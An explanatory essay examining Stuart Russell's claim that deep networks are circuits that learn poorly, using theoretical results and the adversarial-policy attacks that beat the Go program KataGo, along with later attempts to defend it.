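# Stuart Russell on the limits of deep learning: the circuit argument, the Go attacks and the record so far

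## Russell's argument that deep networks are circuits and that circuits learn poorly

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. For several years he has argued that deep learning, the method behind most of today's prominent AI systems, cannot produce general intelligence by itself.

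A deep network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and sends on the total, usually after replacing a negative total with zero. Training sets the weights through a procedure called gradient descent, which runs examples through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, so nobody has to write the rules of the task by hand. A large language model (LLM) is a deep network trained in this way to predict text, and its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer design, in which every layer can draw on information from any earlier point in the text.

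Russell makes four claims, and any of them could be false even if the others are true. The first is that deep networks are poorly suited to general knowledge, and the second is that they lack real understanding. The third is that scaling, which means adding data, parameters or computing power while keeping the basic method, will not by itself lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can quickly learn to perform well at any task humans can do well. The fourth is that the field will return to systems built from separate modules with a clear meaning.

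Scoring these claims requires their wording, because Russell often hedges; their dates, because a fair remark about the models of 2022 may be false of those of 2026; and some idea of what would count against them. The wording in the table comes from Russell's essay *If We Succeed* (2022), The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* with him in early 2023, and Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a podcast.

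| Claim | Russell's wording | Where and when | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks represent knowledge badly | Programs are "massively more expressive and capable than circuits" | Stellar Moments, February 2026 | Networks that learn a general rule from few examples and apply it to cases of any size |
| Networks lack understanding | LLMs "probably don't know anything at all" | The Innovator, early 2023 | Answers that stay right when irrelevant details change |
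| Scaling alone will not reach AGI | Hopes resting on more data or computing power "seem overly optimistic" | Russell, spring 2022 | AGI reached by enlarging existing methods |
| The field will return to modular systems | A swing back is "likely" in the coming decade | Russell, spring 2022 | Leading systems in 2032 that are still networks trained end to end |

Russell's claim about representation supports the rest of his argument. He gave the limits of circuits in capturing general knowledge as one of his reasons for expecting a return to modular systems.

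### Circuits and programs

A circuit, in Russell's argument, is a fixed network of elements that does a bounded amount of computation in one pass from input to output. He told the psychologist Steven Pinker that deep learning's achievement was the discovery that people can train far more complicated circuits than anyone had guessed (*Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*, Future of Life Institute, 2020). In 2023 he told a World Economic Forum podcast that LLMs are "enormous circuits" with perhaps a trillion adjustable parameters. A program, by contrast, has variables, loops and recursion (a rule that refers back to itself), so one short description can cover cases of any size. Russell also thinks it matters that rules in logical and programming languages can refer to things as basic units, while some circuit languages cannot refer to things at all.

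In the board game Go, for example, two players place black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, which is captured or survives as a whole. A programmer can define membership in one line of code, with a stone belonging to a group if it touches a stone of its colour in that group. This recursive definition works for groups of any size or shape.

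In a network where each layer passes information only between neighbouring points, a point has information about adjacent stones after one layer and about stones two steps away after two layers. Information must travel 29 steps to get from one end of a 30-stone chain to the other, so the network needs about 30 layers, and a 20-layer network cannot connect the two ends. Even with enough layers, training has to teach the same operation, "extend the group by one more stone", many times over, because each layer normally has its own weights.

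In *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015), Russell compared the length of the rules of chess in three formal languages to show how much longer a description gets without variables. The rules take about one page in first-order logic, which has variables and phrases such as "for every square". They take about 100,000 pages in propositional logic, which has no variables and so requires a separate statement for each combination of piece, square and move. They would take about 10³⁸ pages as a finite automaton, which lists whole situations and the transitions between them. Russell put Boolean circuits in the same family as propositional logic.

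The chess figures overstate the handicap of an actual deep network. Networks for images and board games usually apply the same weights at every point of the grid, and transformers apply the same weights at every position in a text. This partly serves the same purpose as the phrase "for every square". But an ordinary network does not share weights between layers, which causes trouble with the 30-stone chain.

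### What networks can compute

Circuits could be a poor medium in two ways. A rule might require an unreasonably large circuit to represent it, which is a limit on expressive power. Or a circuit of reasonable size might be able to represent the rule, but training might fail to find it, which is a limit on learning. Russell's remarks don't distinguish between these limits, and the evidence for each is different.

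*Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) gives a general procedure for turning essentially any circuit into a deep network by replacing each logic gate with a small network that does the same job. The results extend to exact simulation of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and the paper concludes that no reasoning task is beyond the reach of neural networks. This is consistent with Russell's premise that networks are circuits. As he would predict, the construction trades running time for size. In the simplest translation, a loop that a program runs a thousand times becomes a thousand copies of the loop's contents. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (2022) likewise notes that every efficient algorithm has an equivalent circuit, but that the circuit's size grows with the algorithm's running time while the program's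 length stays the same.

Some neural networks also contain loops, so not every neural network is a circuit. In a recurrent network, the output of one step becomes part of the input to the next. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in 1992 that such a network can emulate any Turing machine, according to *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024). Their proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision, which no real machine has.

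Sharper results exist for the transformer, and they favour Russell when the model is limited to a single pass. *Saturated Transformers Are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2022), by William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and Noah Smith, proves the result in its title for transformers with a simplified attention mechanism, which is what "saturated" means. A threshold circuit consists of gates that switch on when enough of their inputs are on, and constant depth means that the number of layers stays the same however long the input gets. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), by Merrill and Sabharwal, reaches a similar conclusion for transformers with limited numerical precision, which are closer to the ones in use. On standard assumptions in complexity theory, it follows that a transformer of fixed depth cannot, in one pass, solve certain problems that an ordinary program solves easily. One of these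 is deciding whether two points in an arbitrarily large network are connected, which is the stone-group problem on a board of unlimited size.

Transformers need less depth than the 30-stone example suggests. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers can solve the connection problem if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Each stone starts out linked to its neighbours. In the first round, the network follows the neighbours' links and so connects each stone to those two steps away. Each later round follows the links of the stones just reached, which doubles the distance to four steps, then eight, sixteen and thirty-two. Five rounds cover a chain of 30 stones, and nine would cover any chain that fits on a Go board. This works only if distant points can exchange information directly, as they can in a transformer. A network that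 passes information only between neighbouring points needs about 30 layers for the 30-stone chain.

An LLM can also compute for more steps than a single pass allows by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it then reads back. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this adds. If the number of intermediate steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can recognise every pattern that a finite automaton can. If it can grow as any polynomial of the input length, transformers with a small change to the standard design can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, the usual mathematical standard for efficient computation. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025)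 describes a related construction, in which the prompt encodes the weights of a virtual network and a longer response corresponds to a deeper network.

So an LLM with a chain of thought is a circuit inside a loop, with its own text as working memory. Russell's description fits each pass through the network but not the whole system. The 2026 contrast between circuits and programs is out of date as a statement about what such systems can compute.

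A more direct reply is that LLMs now write and run programs. If asked which stones on a board are connected, a current model can write the recursive rule in a dozen lines of code, run it on a chain of any length and read the result. Russell is sceptical about AI in software engineering, but according to Stellar Moments, his doubt is that the time people spend checking and repairing generated code may cancel out the productivity gains. That is a separate question from whether a model can write a working program, which models in late 2026 do routinely.

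A defender of Russell could reasonably reply that when the model writes a program to do the job, the general rule is in the program, which is where Russell said general rules belong. The network's weights may still hold no such rule, and the program doesn't help with anything the network does without writing code, such as judging a Go position at a glance. But the network is a circuit, and it had to learn how to write the program, so Russell's argument has to rest on how circuits learn.

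### Whether circuits learn poorly

Russell links representation to learning by arguing that expressive languages give "concise—and hence learnable—models". Learning theory has a standard argument for this link. There are 2ᴸ possible rules that are L bits long. A rule that is wrong in a fraction ε of cases agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, so the chance that at least one such rule agrees with all of them is at most 2ᴸ(1 − ε)ᵐ. That chance becomes small once m is somewhat larger than 0.7 × L/ε. The number of examples that guarantees a good result therefore grows in proportion to the length of the rule, and a rule 100,000 times longer needs about 100,000 times as many examples for the same guarantee.

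But the calculation gives a sufficient number of examples, and a learner may need far fewer, as deep networks often do. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, recounts a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which networks with millions of parameters could fit random labels perfectly, and so had enough capacity to memorise their training data, yet generalised well when the labels were real. One common explanation is that gradient descent favours simple solutions among the many that fit. If so, the number of weights is a poor measure of the length of the rule a network has in effect learned.

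Short programs, however, are hard to find. Gradient descent depends on the fact that a slight change to a weight usually changes a network's behaviour only slightly, whereas changing one symbol in a program usually breaks it. This is a large part of why the field trains circuits.

None of this shows that networks find the general rule when there is one. Freeborn cites a simple test by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network to return whatever number it received, a task a program can do in one line. The training examples were all even numbers. The network gave correct answers for other even numbers near those examples but nonsense for odd ones.

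Theoretical results are more encouraging about what training could achieve. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows how to build a network that carries out any efficient learning algorithm when trained by gradient descent. But the builder has to design the network around the chosen algorithm, so the proof is weak evidence about networks that start from random weights. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) bears more directly on Russell's worry because length generalisation means success on problems longer than those in training. The one-line rule for stones generalises in this way automatically.

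Russell's own evidence is mostly about quantities of data. In the 2020 conversation he pointed out that a child can learn what a giraffe is from one crude drawing in a picture book, while a deep learning system needed thousands to millions of examples to learn a comparable concept. By February 2026 he was comparing four or five examples for a person with perhaps four or five billion for a machine. He also argued that approaches based on programs would need much less data and energy, according to *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, Infinity Compliance's repost of a news article from the same month.

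The comparison includes the network's general training but leaves out the child's earlier learning. A child who meets a giraffe has already spent years looking at objects and animals, and Russell stressed that nobody can learn reliably from one example without a great deal of prior knowledge. A fair comparison would use a network that has already had its general training. Such a model can often pick up an invented word or an unfamiliar format from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, so "billions of examples per concept" does not describe a trained LLM in use. Russell partly anticipated this in 2020, when he granted "some truth" to the idea that features a network has accumulated could make the next concept easier to learn.

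His complaint is much stronger as a description of the general training itself. In *If We Succeed* he noted that language systems process thousands of times more text than any human has ever read. It is harder to say whether circuits are to blame. A child also has senses, a body and whatever evolution has built in, so the amount of text is not a like-for-like comparison. And no system that learns programs directly has matched the breadth of an LLM, so we can't check whether one would need less data to do so.

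### What "understanding" could mean

Russell tends to explain understanding with examples of systems that lack it. He told The Innovator about a chatbot that correctly said an elephant is bigger than a cat but, when asked which of the two is not bigger than the other, answered that neither was bigger. In his view, a system that knew things would hold consistent facts and answer from a model of the world. After his team's attacks on Go programs, he similarly said that the programs had perhaps learned "many fragmentary approximations" to the concept of a group without learning the concept itself.

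Judging these examples requires a definition of understanding, preferably one that does not exclude machines by requiring a human mind. Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University London, offers one. A system understands some property of a target when it contains an adequate internal model of the target, the model tracks the property without memorising it, stable links connect the parts of the model to the parts of the target, and the system can use the model to derive predictions. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe could forecast Mars's position from his tables of observations, Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a law of force.

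Memorisation is at the bottom of the scale, and Freeborn defines it as a failure to compress the data. Let L(D) be the length of the data written out in full, L(H) the length of a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the length of what remains to be specified once the hypothesis is given. The hypothesis captures a pattern only if L(H) + L(D | H) is less than L(D). This is close to Russell's preference for concise models. But a network can also compress its data by relying on the wrong feature, such as the background of a photograph, so Freeborn adds a robustness test, which checks whether the predictions hold when the features that should not matter are changed and the structure that does matter is kept.

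Freeborn disagrees with Russell about the form the knowledge has to take. He thinks a physicist who catches a ball without solving any equations still has a genuine, tacit understanding of something about its flight. He also trained a network with 4,481 parameters on individual points in space around a torus, a ring-shaped surface. The training data did not specify that the shape had a hole, but the surface the network learned had one. He thinks the network, together with the procedure that reads off the surface, has a structural understanding of that fact, even though nothing in the network resembles a program for making rings.

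Freeborn's broader hypothesis is that deep networks often have real but "fractured" understanding: they track true regularities, but in many locally reliable pieces that do not reduce to a few reusable principles. He leaves LLMs for separate treatment, because one would first have to ask whether they understand language and then whether that gives them an understanding of the world. In Go, it is much clearer what a network has to understand. Whether two stones belong to the same group does not depend on where the chain lies, how long it is or whether it bends back on itself, so a player that understands groups should pass the robustness test when any of these change. A network with a fractured understanding could pass on shapes that are common in ordinary games and fail on a rare one, and this fault would barely affect its win rate against ordinary opponents.

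## How the attacks on KataGo worked

In 2022 a team that included Russell found a rare shape of this kind by training a program to play against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). Their program won almost every game by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. An earlier attack, which the team published in November 2022, got KataGo to end games too soon, and Go players objected that it exploited a scoring rule.

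### Go and KataGo

The players take turns to place a stone or pass. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, even if its stones are still on the board. The game ends when both players pass one after the other. The team used area scoring, which gives players a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point that only their stones surround. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second.

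David Wu released KataGo in 2019. It combines a deep network with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves. The network has two main outputs for any position: a policy, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. The search starts from the current position and adds new positions one at a time. It follows a line of play, and at each of KataGo's own turns it takes the move c with the highest score on this formula:

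V(c) + α × P(c) × √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far after move c, and P(c) is the policy's probability for that move. S counts the positions examined from this point in the line, S(c) counts those examined after c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves with a high policy probability that the search has barely examined, and it shrinks as S(c) grows. At the opponent's turns, the search uses the same method to look for the moves that are worst for KataGo. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates its averages. After examining a set number of positions, called visits, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

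Search can therefore overrule the network's first choice of move. But the values it averages come from the same network, so if the network misjudges every position along a line of play, the search won't find the mistake until it reaches the capture.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training pushed its policy towards the moves the search favoured, and its value estimates towards the results of the games. Wang and colleagues estimated that the version they attacked plays at the level of a weak professional when it doesn't search, and better than any human with 128 or more visits per move.

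### How the adversary learned to win

An adversarial policy is a player trained to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well in general. Adam Gleave, Russell and four colleagues had tried the idea on simulated robots in 2020, but the robots they attacked were well below human level. With KataGo, the idea could be tested on a superhuman opponent.

The team froze KataGo, so it could not learn from its losses. The adversary could run any position through KataGo's network and use the outputs, but it had no access to the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. During the games, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

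The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's and started from random weights. It trained on games against KataGo but learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. Its search resembled KataGo's except in how it modeled the opponent. An ordinary Go program searches as if its opponent played the same way it does. The adversary's search instead drew KataGo's moves from KataGo's own policy, so it looked for positions in which KataGo in particular would go wrong.

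This models KataGo accurately when it plays without search, but underestimates it when it plays with search. A more exact variant ran KataGo's full search at each of those turns. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, that could require about 2.5 million network evaluations for a single move, so the team mostly used the simpler version.

A random network loses nearly every game to a strong opponent, so it learns little. The team therefore started the adversary against early, weaker versions of KataGo, which Wu had made public. Once the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version. For the cyclic attack, the team then raised the strongest version's search in steps, from 2 visits to 131,072, and required the adversary to reach a 75% win rate before most of these steps.

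Tony Wang invented the adversary's basic search method and ran many of the experiments. Gleave managed the project, suggested the staged training and wrote most of the paper. Russell is the last of its eleven authors. The paper credits him and Sergey Levine, another Berkeley professor, with "guidance and general feedback", so he helped supervise the work but did not build the attack.

### The early-ending attack

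In the November 2022 attack, the adversary took a small territory in one corner and let KataGo have the rest of the board. It then scattered weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo could easily have captured most of them, but passed first. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard rule set for computer Go, stones still on the board generally count as alive. The adversary scored its corner, while its scattered stones stopped KataGo from scoring much of the area around them.

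Without search, KataGo lost 1,047 of 1,048 games to this adversary, which was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues examined 250 games closely. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and it won the other three, in which it did not pass. After its final move in every game, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5%. Its predicted margin of victory averaged about 135 points, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86.

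Many Go players were unimpressed. Human players agree at the end of a game which stones are dead and remove them, so KataGo would have won under human rules. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, several commenters argued that KataGo had played by the rules it was trained on and that the team had scored the games by different ones.

That version of the objection is wrong. Wang replied that the adversary had used KataGo's own training rules. Those rules let a player leave enemy stones uncaptured only inside territory whose surrounding stones could not be captured even if the opponent made any number of moves in a row. KataGo's territory in the published games did not meet that condition. One critic checked the definition and withdrew the claim. The team had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass sooner for the convenience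 of human opponents. KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, and Wu estimated that the rules in question, allowing for minor differences, were used in between a few per cent and 20% of its training data.

A better objection was that the attack hardly affected KataGo as people use it, with search. The network's policy suggests moves to the search, and even a brief search should show that passing loses if the opponent passes too. A commenter on LessWrong relayed that Wu had gotten the network without search to raise its probability of passing, but could not get KataGo to make the losing pass when it used even a tiny amount of search.

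The team's later figures support this objection. In 2022 it had reported a win rate of over 50% against KataGo near superhuman strength, and one early abstract gave over 80% at 64 visits. For the next version of the paper, the team repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches. At 8 visits, the adversary won 88% of games when it used the exact model of KataGo's search, but 15% with the model that needed less computation. At 16 visits it won 8% with the exact model, and from 32 visits the attack did not work. The attack had exposed a real error in the network, but the new results did not support the claim that it worked against near-superhuman play.

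### The cyclic attack

The team then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when its remaining legal moves were all inside its own secure territory. The patch barely affected KataGo's strength, and the early-ending adversary lost all 1,600 games against it. The team trained a new adversary against the patched program. This adversary learned the cyclic attack, which gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and misjudge the ring's safety until the adversary captures it.

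FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the authors worked, goes through one such game in its *Game analysis*. The adversary played White against the patched KataGo, which had 1,600 visits per move. White played the opening so badly that by move 9 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage.

On move 20, White began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board that was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere White played mostly near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. On move 74, White began to use the dead-looking stones as part of an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, KataGo's stones in the top left formed a closed loop while White closed in on it.

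KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189 and still won by a huge margin. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the right move. KataGo did not play it, and after White's move 189 the ring could not escape. The game lasted another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

KataGo's estimates were often wrong until just before the capture. In another game, with 4,096 visits, its estimated chance of winning was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. The estimate swung three more times before the adversary captured the ring on move 273.

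The team also tested the cyclic adversary on KataGo without the patch, in case the patch had created the weakness. This was sensible because another adversary did learn to exploit the patch, but the cyclic attack worked just as well without it. The table gives both attacks' win rates against unpatched KataGo, with a dash where the paper gives no figure.

| KataGo's visits per move | Early-ending attack | Cyclic attack |
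|---|---|---|
| No search | 99.9% | 100% |
| 8 | 88% | – |
| 16 | 8% | – |
| 4,096 | – | 97.3% |
| 1 million | – | 82% |
| 10 million | – | 72% |

The 97.3% figure comes from 1,000 games with KataGo set to play far better than any human. The figure for 10 million visits comes from only 25 games, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 88%. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. All these games used a version of KataGo from before December 2022, when Wu began to add ring positions to its training.

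The attack became this strong only with long training. An earlier cyclic adversary, trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits, won about 73% of games against the patched program at 2,048 visits. Training the final adversary took just under 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo, though less than 2% as many games. Most of the adversary's computing power went into running KataGo's own search during the later stages. Partway through training, after using 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, the adversary already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

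More search helped KataGo, up to a point. The team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But the adversary learned to set its traps further ahead. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win in games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves after it in games that the fully trained adversary won against 10 million visits. The team also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, and KataGo still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion visits.

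### Weak opponents, other programs and a human attacker

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but its wins are evidence of a blind spot only if it isn't simply a better Go player than KataGo. Wang, a novice at Go, tested this by playing both adversaries. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he beat the cyclic adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the early-ending adversary twice, by more than 250 points. The adversaries were at some disadvantage, because their search still predicted his moves as if he were KataGo. But the cyclic adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

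With no further training, the same adversary also beat the superhuman programs Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves, and the best humans almost never beat these programs. Wang added that the wins came from the cyclic attack, which is good evidence that the other two programs share the weakness. A bug peculiar to KataGo could not explain the separate result of Timbers and colleagues, who trained an attacker against a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero and won 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits.

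Pelrine showed that a person could also carry out the attack. He studied the adversary's games, then played without computer help. He would build a group for the program to surround, then surround the program's ring of stones, and secure enough of the rest of the board for capturing the ring to decide the game. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest program there. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it a head start of three, five and finally nine stones. With nine extra stones, a top human player would be almost certain to beat any opponent.

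## What the Go results show about understanding

Russell took these games as evidence about machine intelligence in general. In February 2023 he told the Financial Times that people had again been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". Gary Marcus quoted the remark with approval in *David beats Go-liath*. He had long wondered whether AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, understood Go deeply or relied in part on huge amounts of data. Marcus took Pelrine's wins as a reminder that nobody can be sure such systems will cope with new circumstances, and he saw the same problem in driverless cars and chatbots.

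Russell was more cautious that July in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee. He wrote that the apparently superhuman performance of deep learning systems "may sometimes be illusory" because they may fail to generalise to situations unlike their training data. He also wrote that an "average human player" could beat the Go programs with a style of play that would give a human opponent no trouble. That makes the feat sound easier than it was, because Pelrine is a strong amateur who learned the method from the adversary's games, although other players have since repeated it.

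These remarks suggest an argument with two inferences. The first is that because KataGo fails on a basic concept of Go, it never had the concept. The second is that if a network with so much training and skill never formed the concept, deep networks in general do not form concepts of this kind. Russell hedges both inferences, with a "perhaps" about what the programs learned and a "may sometimes" about deep learning, but his wider case depends on both.

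### What KataGo gets wrong

KataGo already has the recursive rule that determines which stones form a group, in the ordinary code that removes captured stones from the board. That code also counts each group's liberties exactly and passes part of the result to the network, through separate inputs that mark the stones of groups with one, two and three liberties. The network therefore receives the correct count for a ring close to capture but has to compute any larger count itself.

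KataGo misjudges whether the ring is safe. That depends on the liberties of the ring and of the groups around and inside it, and on which side can capture first. No simple rule decides this for every position, so a player could know exactly which stones form the ring and still misjudge its safety. But in the positions used in the attack, a novice who counts liberties can see the danger.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the LessWrong forum, reports Wu's explanation that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works when a group branches like a tree but fails when it forms a loop. One simple method with this fault would be for each stone to add its own liberties to the totals arriving from its neighbours and pass on the sum. On a branching chain, each total comes from a separate branch, so the sum is right. On a ring of 30 stones, however, a total that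 has travelled 30 steps arrives back where it started, and the stone adds the same liberties again. The ring then seems to have many more liberties than it does. Small loops, such as a solid block of four stones, occur in almost every game, so ordinary training would correct the error there.

The post's author doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has interior liberties. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, since KataGo handles interior liberties when there is no large loop but consistently fails when there is one.

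Miscounting may explain why KataGo comes to rate a ring as safe, but not why it keeps that rating once it receives the correct count. Shortly before the capture, the ring would usually have had three liberties or fewer, and the network receives counts that low as exact inputs, yet KataGo often still expected to win.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. They compared its activations (the numbers its units send on) layer by layer for a position with a ring and for the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activations were similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 they differed sharply in a few channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. The team then gave the ring position to a later version of KataGo that had trained on rings. The differences between the old and new versions followed a similar pattern in those channels.

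So the network responds to whether the ring is closed, and later training changed the part of the network that responds. This is compatible with Wu's explanation, because breaking a loop would stop the double counting. But the evidence is only correlational. To show that these channels cause the blunder, someone would have to alter them and see KataGo's judgement change.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) offers the same kind of evidence about a different skill, reading ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board with a series of threats. The paper traces Leela Zero's evaluation of ladders to a small number of its network's components. A single stone on the far side of the board can decide whether a ladder works, so a network that can take account of that stone has learned more than a collection of local shapes.

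KataGo judges the safety of groups better than any human in nearly all the positions that occur in normal games, but it fails on one family of shapes. Saying it "never had the concept" is therefore too strong. Russell's phrase "many fragmentary approximations" is more accurate and is close to what Freeborn calls fractured understanding.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

A person who has seen the trap can explain to a novice how to avoid it. If KataGo had a nearly complete concept of safety, a moderate number of examples should likewise be enough to fix the fault. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this with three kinds of defence. They wanted a program that would not make game-losing blunders a human would avoid, and that an attacker could not learn to beat without a lot of compute.

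Wu had already begun the first kind of defence, positional adversarial training, in which KataGo plays itself from positions that arise in the attack. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written ring positions. The share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as players online found other kinds of ring. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further. It still attacked rings, though in a slightly different way, and won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits and seven of 40 at 100,000.

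Tseng and colleagues attacked later networks, which had received more than twice as much of this training. A new cyclic adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from that adversary's games to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng's team then trained another adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

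They also found a "gift" attack, which does not involve rings. The adversary gets KataGo to give it two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return, but the capture would repeat an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which the team estimated that the network becomes superhuman. It needed only 6% as much computing power as KataGo's training, but it did much worse when KataGo searched more. KataGo's mistake is odd, because the network has an input that marks moves the superko rule forbids, and the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

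For the second defence, the team put the 2022 KataGo network through nine rounds of training against adversaries. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself until it stopped improving against that adversary. Then a new adversary trained against the improved KataGo. At 256 visits, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it had trained against, but the adversary from the last round still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

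All of these adversaries attacked rings. They varied a ring's size, its position and the stones inside it. These changes seem slight to a human and don't make the ring harder to defend. The team also trained a separate adversary that had not played any of the intermediate versions of KataGo. After training with less than 5% of KataGo's computing power, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The nine rounds had therefore made KataGo harder to beat.

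For the third defence, the team changed the type of network. KataGo's is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from nearby points. Wu had suggested that this design led the network to judge groups by a local method that fails on large ones. The team replaced the network with a vision transformer, a transformer that takes in a grid instead of text, and trained it from scratch through self-play. They estimated that the new program reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. An adversary with some further training beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

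| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
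| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer result bears on the circuit argument because it helps separate what a network can represent from what it learns. The transformer had 16 layers, and each could pass information between distant points. It misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board, where seven rounds of doubling would be enough to trace any chain. Even if each round takes two layers, the transformer probably had enough depth to follow a ring from end to end, but it did not learn to judge rings correctly. This supports the claim that circuits learn poorly more than the claim that they cannot express the rule.

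KataGo has kept training since the team attacked the May 2024 network, so the 56% figure may not hold for 2026 versions. According to the game designer Frank Lantz, members of an online computer Go community still look for positions that KataGo misreads so that they can train it on them. They usually find these misreadings in very complicated fights over whether a group lives.

KataGo is very strong in ordinary play. *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (Go Magic, 2026) explains that humans can no longer compete with top programs on even terms, so Shin, the world's strongest professional, played an official match against KataGo in 2026 with a two-stone head start and a time advantage. Shin won 2–1, according to the website Live in the Future, but a win with that much help is not evidence of a blind spot. It would be wrong to call the program's skill "illusory", though the word fairly describes the belief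 that this skill extends to every position.

### Practice, human blind spots and self-play

The adversary trained against an opponent that could not learn from its losses. A professional who lost a game to a strange encirclement would be wary in the next one. Nobody has run a comparable search for weaknesses in a person, which would require erasing the person's memory after every game.

Wang and colleagues defend the set-up on the grounds that companies commonly deploy trained systems with fixed weights. That is a good reason to worry about security, but it does not make the comparison with humans fair. They also point out that perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, so KataGo was bound to have some weakness. The existence of a winning attack is therefore weak evidence about KataGo's understanding. The type of mistake is more informative, because novices can learn to avoid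 it. The adversary's long practice explains how the researchers found the mistake but does not explain why KataGo makes it.

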